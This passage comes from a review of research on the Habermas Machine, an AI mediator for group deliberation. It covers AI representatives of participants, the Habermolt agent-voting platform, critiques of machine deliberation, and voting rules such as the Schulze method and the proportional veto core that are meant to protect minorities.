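The team fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the critique that a given person would have written. The data came from 1,662 rounds with the Habermas Machine's mediator, involving 2,290 participants. These model representatives replaced people only at the critique step, so the mediator still received people's own opinions.

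Each model received the question, the person's opinion, the draft statement, and what the person had written about other questions. These earlier texts helped far more than demographic details such as age, religion and voting history. Adding the demographics to these texts made hardly any difference, which supports treating people as individuals rather than as members of a category.

One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model generated a response that agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The larger one's response also agreed but kept the warning.

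Jarrett and colleagues tested the representatives on 462 people whose data they had kept out of training. They replaced either one randomly chosen person's critique or the whole group's critiques with model-written ones, and had the mediator write a new revised statement. The predicted agreement of the people whose critiques were replaced fell significantly in both cases when the models had no fine-tuning, but fell little or not at all when the models were fine-tuned.

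A larger language model also compared these statements with ones based on the real critiques. When only one critique was artificial, the choice of representative mattered little, and even the small untuned model came within 13 per cent of the ceiling. When all the critiques were artificial, the small model's gap widened to 30 per cent, and the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the others.

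No human judged the results. The predicted agreement came from a reward model built for the DeepMind team's earlier work, so if that model predicts certain people's agreement poorly, the test would not reveal it. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation. They present the representatives as a simulation tool that helps designers improve a procedure before real people use it, and reject them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

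### Does the mediator ignore outliers?

Jarrett and colleagues say that replacing one critique changed so little because the mediator "disregards outlier critiques". This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that minority opinions gained weight after the critique phase.

Both observations could be true. Two dissenters in a group of five may send similar critiques, while an outlier is alone. The minority weights are averages over many groups, so they can rise even if some lone dissenters get no weight. An outlying critique may also be bad. The untuned models tended to argue about the policy instead of commenting on the draft, and a mediator should probably give those arguments little weight.

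The paper does not support the remark with a separate measurement, and its results suggest that "disregards" is too strong, since one poor critique was enough to lower the predicted agreement of the person it represented. The worry is still serious for pluralism, because a sincere but unusual objection can look much like an irrelevant one. Measuring the weights separately for people who were alone in their group would help settle the matter.

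### When representatives know too little

People may also choose to tell their representatives very little. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models this as a game between two people. Each representative starts with a guess about the average person's preference and moves towards its user's real preference as the user makes the effort to reveal more. The group decision is the average of what the two representatives report.

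Suppose, with invented figures, that the initial guess is 50 on a scale of 100, Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 30. If both reveal enough to move their representatives halfway from the guess to their actual views, the representatives report 65 and 40, and the decision is 52.5. In person, Alice and Bob would have settled on 55. Using representatives is slightly better for Bob and worse for Alice, because her views are further from the guess.

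In this model, people on opposite sides of the guess reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. People on the same side are tempted to reveal less and rely on what the other discloses. Someone whose views are close to the guess may have no reason to reveal anything. The people least like the assumed average user therefore have to reveal the most to be represented well, so delegation can recreate the problem that pluralistic alignment is meant to solve.

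### Habermolt in use

Habermolt, the platform where AI agents vote in a Schulze election, offers some evidence from real use because Low and colleagues, including Bakker, opened it to the public. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It can then join new discussions while the user is away, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The user can correct any of this later, and the platform recalculates the winner.

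By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who completed one may differ from the rest, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, one would expect this pattern if the model fell back on its own default view where it lacked information about its users.

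Jarrett and colleagues used their representatives only in simulation. Habermolt instead relies on human oversight, which its users have hardly exercised so far. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted opinions ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting an agent's memory also leaves its old contributions to similar discussions unchanged, so users with the busiest agents have the most to fix.

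### Lost dialogue

One advocate of alignment assemblies has compared delegated deliberation to sending a robot to the gym, where it may lift impressive weights but its owner gets no exercise. The advocate was criticising the Habermas Machine, which they described as software that interviews people and then has their digital twins deliberate in simulation. That description is much closer to Habermolt than to the 2024 system, whose participants did their own writing, criticising and voting. The objection to Habermolt is strong if deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. Users might still reconsider their views after reading a winning statement, but Low and colleagues cannot yet measure this.

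A related objection does apply to the 2024 system. In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating, because friction between people is how they come to understand each other's values. He points out that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants. This is a gap in the evidence, because a group can endorse a well-written compromise while its members think no better of each other.

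Palomo Hernández adds that the machine rests on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but they need not reach it, and any result stays open to challenge. Palomo Hernández contends that the machine makes agreement the necessary result and reduces citizens to supplying and rating text.

The DeepMind team does not seem to have replied directly. However, the *Science* paper acknowledges that participants may still hold different views after deliberation, and a group statement can record disagreement, which answers part of the charge. The procedure always returns a winning statement, but participants can give it a low rating. They still cannot question one another or defend a position against an objection.

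Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers and a language model chose the questions, but concedes that choosing them is not strictly part of the system and that a group could bring its own. The same complaint applies to the companies' consultations. OpenAI selected the prompts its participants saw. Huang and colleagues wrote the opening statements and decided which later ones were relevant, although people on Polis could add rules that nobody had asked them about.

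## How social-choice and pluralistic-alignment researchers have judged the system, 2024–2026

Sætra and Palomo Hernández doubt that people who interact only with a machine are deliberating. Specialists in social choice and pluralistic alignment have mostly asked a narrower question, whether the Habermas Machine is fair to minorities when it combines views. Their answers depend partly on what kind of system they take it to be.

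### Where the literature places it

Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey separates two lines of research. "Social choice for AI" uses voting theory to examine and redesign how developers train models, while "AI for social choice" uses AI to help groups of people make decisions. The survey is about the first and mentions the Habermas Machine once, in a short closing passage on the second. On this reading, the machine is a tool for human groups, should be judged by whether it serves them well, and has no bearing on how a chatbot should answer the public. The boundary is not sharp, though, because the survey also lists consensus statements among the ways a developer could use several reward models trained for different parts of a population.

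Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, are stricter about what counts as pluralism. They sort 29 works into a grid by which of three kinds of pluralism each pursues (Overton, steerable or distributional) and whose views serve as the standard. The grid doesn't include DeepMind's 2022 consensus model, and they don't cite the 2024 system. They group the 2022 model with Collective Constitutional AI and a method for helping the worst-off group, and argue that all three have worthwhile aims but that nobody should assume any of them preserves the full spread of disagreement.

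The 2024 roadmap, by contrast, counted the same model as jury-pluralistic because of how it takes in judgments. Wu and Bodhwani look at the model's output, and by their standard a statement that everyone endorses is no evidence of pluralism.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe the Habermas Machine in a paragraph but do not use it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one, Raphael Koster, also worked on the *Science* paper. They see pluralistic alignment as gathering people's preferences and aggregating them "into a single choice", and they think it matters more whether people accept the procedure as legitimate. They would rather have many AI systems, governed by different communities, than one system that tries to represent everybody.

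They also cite the *Science* paper when describing the view, which they reject, that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding and hides an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. That view is hard to reconcile with Tessler and colleagues' position that a group can endorse a statement of its own settled disagreement.

Bakker, who led the 2022 work, has since moved further into pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani's grid includes a benchmark of Overton pluralism that he co-wrote, which suggests that at least one of the machine's designers sees it as connected to pluralistic alignment.

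### A veto for minorities

The main technical criticism comes from Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Both of the Habermas Machine's elections use the Schulze method, which can override a minority in favor of a slight majority, however strongly the minority objects. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions carried weight in the statements, but only on average, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group. The average would be proportional even if half the groups gave their minority twice its share of influence and the other half gave it none.

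They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It contains the options that no group of voters can block, where a group's blocking power grows with its size. Take a coalition T out of n voters. It can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

share of all statements that are in S > 1 − |T|/n

A coalition with 30 per cent of the voters must therefore agree that more than 70 per cent of the statements are better.

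In the example of five people and three statements, three people rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. The Schulze method elects A, while the veto core contains only B. A group can block a statement if the share of statements it prefers to that one is larger than the share of people outside the group. The two dissenters can block A because they prefer both B and C to it, which is 67 per cent of the statements, and they need more than 60 per cent. The majority needs more than 40 per cent, so it can block C, because it prefers both A and B. Nobody can block B, because each side prefers only one of the three statements to it.

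With the scores from the original example, this protection gains the dissenters one point each but loses the three majority members two each. A majority trying to pass a law might reasonably object to losing its favourite, but a group looking for common ground has less reason to, since two of its five members gave A only 3.

Under the veto core, with the machine's usual five people and 16 drafts, one person alone could block the three drafts they like least. Two people could block any draft that both rank below the same ten others. Unlike Polis's scoring, the veto core doesn't require sorting people into groups first, so a scattered minority has the same power as a concentrated one of equal size. Chooi and colleagues suggest that the machine could adopt a voting rule that always picks from the core, or keep its present rule and apply it only to drafts in the core.

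### When copies count

The two approaches also treat near-identical statements differently. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because such statements can't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Under a clone-independent method such as Schulze, the insult is then guaranteed to win, because the 99 neutral statements count as one rival. The veto core counts them separately, so any coalition with more than 1 per cent of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all 99 neutral statements.

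The example is persuasive because the common statements happen to be the decent ones, but the same arithmetic can work against a minority. Suppose 14 of the machine's 16 drafts were versions of A, with one B and one C. The dissenters would prefer only two of the 16 drafts (12.5 per cent) to any version of A, so they could no longer block it. The majority could now block B, because it would prefer the 14 versions of A. Both changes would result from the model writing A more often, with everyone's opinions unchanged.

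Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence. They judge how much influence a coalition deserves by how often the model would write each statement, so they say that voters must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. One option is a base model, which has had no later tuning and seems politically more moderate. Another is to pick voters at random and have a model write from each one's perspective. That would tie the number of statements for a view to the number of people who hold it, but it relies on how the model represents those people's views.

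They also call clone independence brittle because it covers only statements that every voter treats alike, so near-copies can still change a Schulze result. Under both approaches, a minority still depends on the model that writes the statements. Under the Schulze method, the model must write at least one alternative that is acceptable to the minority and can win. Under the veto core, it matters how many acceptable alternatives the model writes.

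### How many statements are enough?

A language model can write endless statements, and nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore allow some slack, ε (epsilon), which raises the threshold for blocking a statement to 1 − |T|/n + ε. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, and it serves as a score, with zero the best. In the example, A scores 0.07, because the dissenters needed 60 per cent and had 67. B scores 0 and C scores 0.27.

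Their algorithm for finding a good statement has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of statements from the model.
2. Pick a person at random, ask which remaining statement they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat the second step, picking at random each time, until one statement is left.

If the batch is large enough, probably no coalition in the whole population can block the surviving statement at the chosen ε. The number of statements needed grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε requires a batch about four times as large, but it does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to these kinds of questions can do substantially better.

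Producing a suitable statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying one. For ε = 0.1, a batch of 30 drafts has a 95 per cent chance of containing a suitable statement, but the algorithm's formula requires about 10,800 to identify one with the same confidence. The first calculation is fairly reassuring about the Habermas Machine, because its 16 drafts would have at least an 81 per cent chance of including a suitable statement. The figure of 10,800 is for the worst case, and no participant could pick the worst text from that many.

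### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested how the rules behave with smaller numbers by simulating 100 voters on each of six topics, using detailed invented profiles. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each profile and ranked all 100 statements as each voter would. The team gave the voting rules only 20 voters and 20 statements but scored their choices against the full 100. They also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement directly, varying how much information it received.

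The table gives the average critical ε in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks from the veto core | 0.1 | less than 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Schulze method | 1.1 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT, given statements and rankings | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT, given statements only | 0.6 | 1.3 | 23.1 |
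| GPT, given the topic only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 1.8 | 17.5 |
| Most first choices wins | 8.7 | 3.4 | – |

The veto rule naturally did best on a test of closeness to the veto core. The Schulze method did about ten times worse, but its average was only half a percentage point. On every topic except abortion, even a random statement scored about one point, so most of these tests hardly separate good methods from bad ones. Borda count, the rule that ordinary reward modelling approximates, beat the Schulze method on all six topics. It also came closest to the core among the standard rules on preference data from real elections and surveys.

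These results make the Schulze method look less dangerous in practice than in theory. Replacing the method in Habermolt also made little difference. But the simulation may have understated the problem. The team picked its most polarising topics by how far average agreement lay from the midpoint of a scale, which would miss a population split evenly between the two extremes, because its average would be the midpoint.

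Chooi and colleagues write that the statements GPT wrote came closer to the core than the Schulze method's choices, but their figures show this on only some topics. Given only the 20 statements, GPT beat the Schulze method on abortion and lost on the other five topics. Given the rankings as well, it won on two of the six.

GPT did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, its attempt to synthesise 20 conservatives' statements scored worse than a statement picked at random. Giving it the voters' profiles instead of their statements cut its score to 10.7 points, still far above the veto rule's 0.1 (lower is better). GPT's performance fell less on other topics. The team attributes the fall to developers tuning these models towards the general population, so that the middle position a model produces doesn't fit a one-sided group. This is a good argument for keeping an explicit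 vote, as the Habermas Machine does, whichever voting rule it uses.

No people took part in these simulations. The team also tested the Schulze method on its own, without the machine's personalised reward model or the critiques that let dissenters object. It is still unknown whether real participants would rather endorse B than A.

### Several statements, or the least satisfied person

Generative social choice, a method by Sara Fish and colleagues, protects minorities by returning several statements, so people who disagree don't have to share one. Gölz and Ariel Procaccia, who both co-wrote the veto-core paper, helped develop the method. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare generative social choice with the Habermas Machine step by step.

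Suppose five statements should represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. A language model writes a statement meant to satisfy its 20th-strongest supporter as much as possible. A model then predicts how each participant would rate the statement, and the 20 strongest supporters count as represented. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people until there are five statements. The aim is to leave no group of 20 who would all prefer some other statement to everything on the list.

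The protection, like the machine's first election, is only as reliable as the model's predictions. Revel and Pénigaud add that participants liked statements from a simply prompted model about as much as those from the full method.

For the five people in the example, a list of two statements could contain A and C, which would include everyone's favourite. B, the only statement in the veto core, would not appear. The list reflects the group's views more accurately, but it is little help to a group that must issue a single statement.

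Blair and Larson keep to a single statement and build it around the least satisfied member. In the example, this also favours B. Their approach differs from the veto core when one person objects alone. With only three statements, one person in five can never block any of them, because that person would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the statements to the one being blocked, and can prefer at most two of the three. If only the least satisfied member's score counts, that person's score can decide the outcome. This protects isolated people better, but it brings back the problems with scores that led the DeepMind team to use rankings.

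### Does one agreed statement hide disagreement?

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have accepted ways of settling conflicts, such as courts and legislatures. They think people would disagree about some things even if they knew more, so an AI system that aims for agreement may end up imposing one group's values on another. Wu and Bodhwani are more concerned that a consensus statement can win everyone's support without showing how many people hold each view, which would mislead an official who treated it as a summary of public opinion.

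Yet a group statement can itself settle a conflict. A citizens' assembly has to recommend something, and members who lose the argument may accept a text they helped revise. That is close to what Leibo and colleagues say a society needs, provided the losers regard the procedure as legitimate. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining views is useful when a system must choose an action, and that a deliberation tool may give neglected arguments more prominence than their number of supporters warrants. They ask designers to make clear whether a tool is meant to describe the balance of opinion or to change it.

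Revel and Pénigaud point out that the machine's design doesn't require consensus, so its designers could prompt it to set out where people disagree. Revel and Pénigaud would use the results to guide public debate but never as binding decisions, partly because a language model's workings are hard to inspect, unlike the way an ordinary ballot turns votes into a result. This concern applies to the machine's simulated election.

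A single statement is easiest to justify when a group has to act and the text makes clear what remains in dispute. It is much harder to justify when someone outside the group wants to know what people believe, which is closer to the situation of training an AI system to serve a whole population.

Researchers could measure how much disagreement a statement leaves out. Wu and Bodhwani propose assessing Overton pluralism by coverage, the share of people's views that an output includes, and validity, the share of views in the output that people support. If a group holds three positions on the voting age and its statement presents two of them, coverage is 67 per cent and validity is 100 per cent. Everyone, including the person whose position is missing, might still endorse the statement if they can accept its conclusion. The outside raters' comparison of the machine with amateur mediators doesn't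 show how many views both left out.
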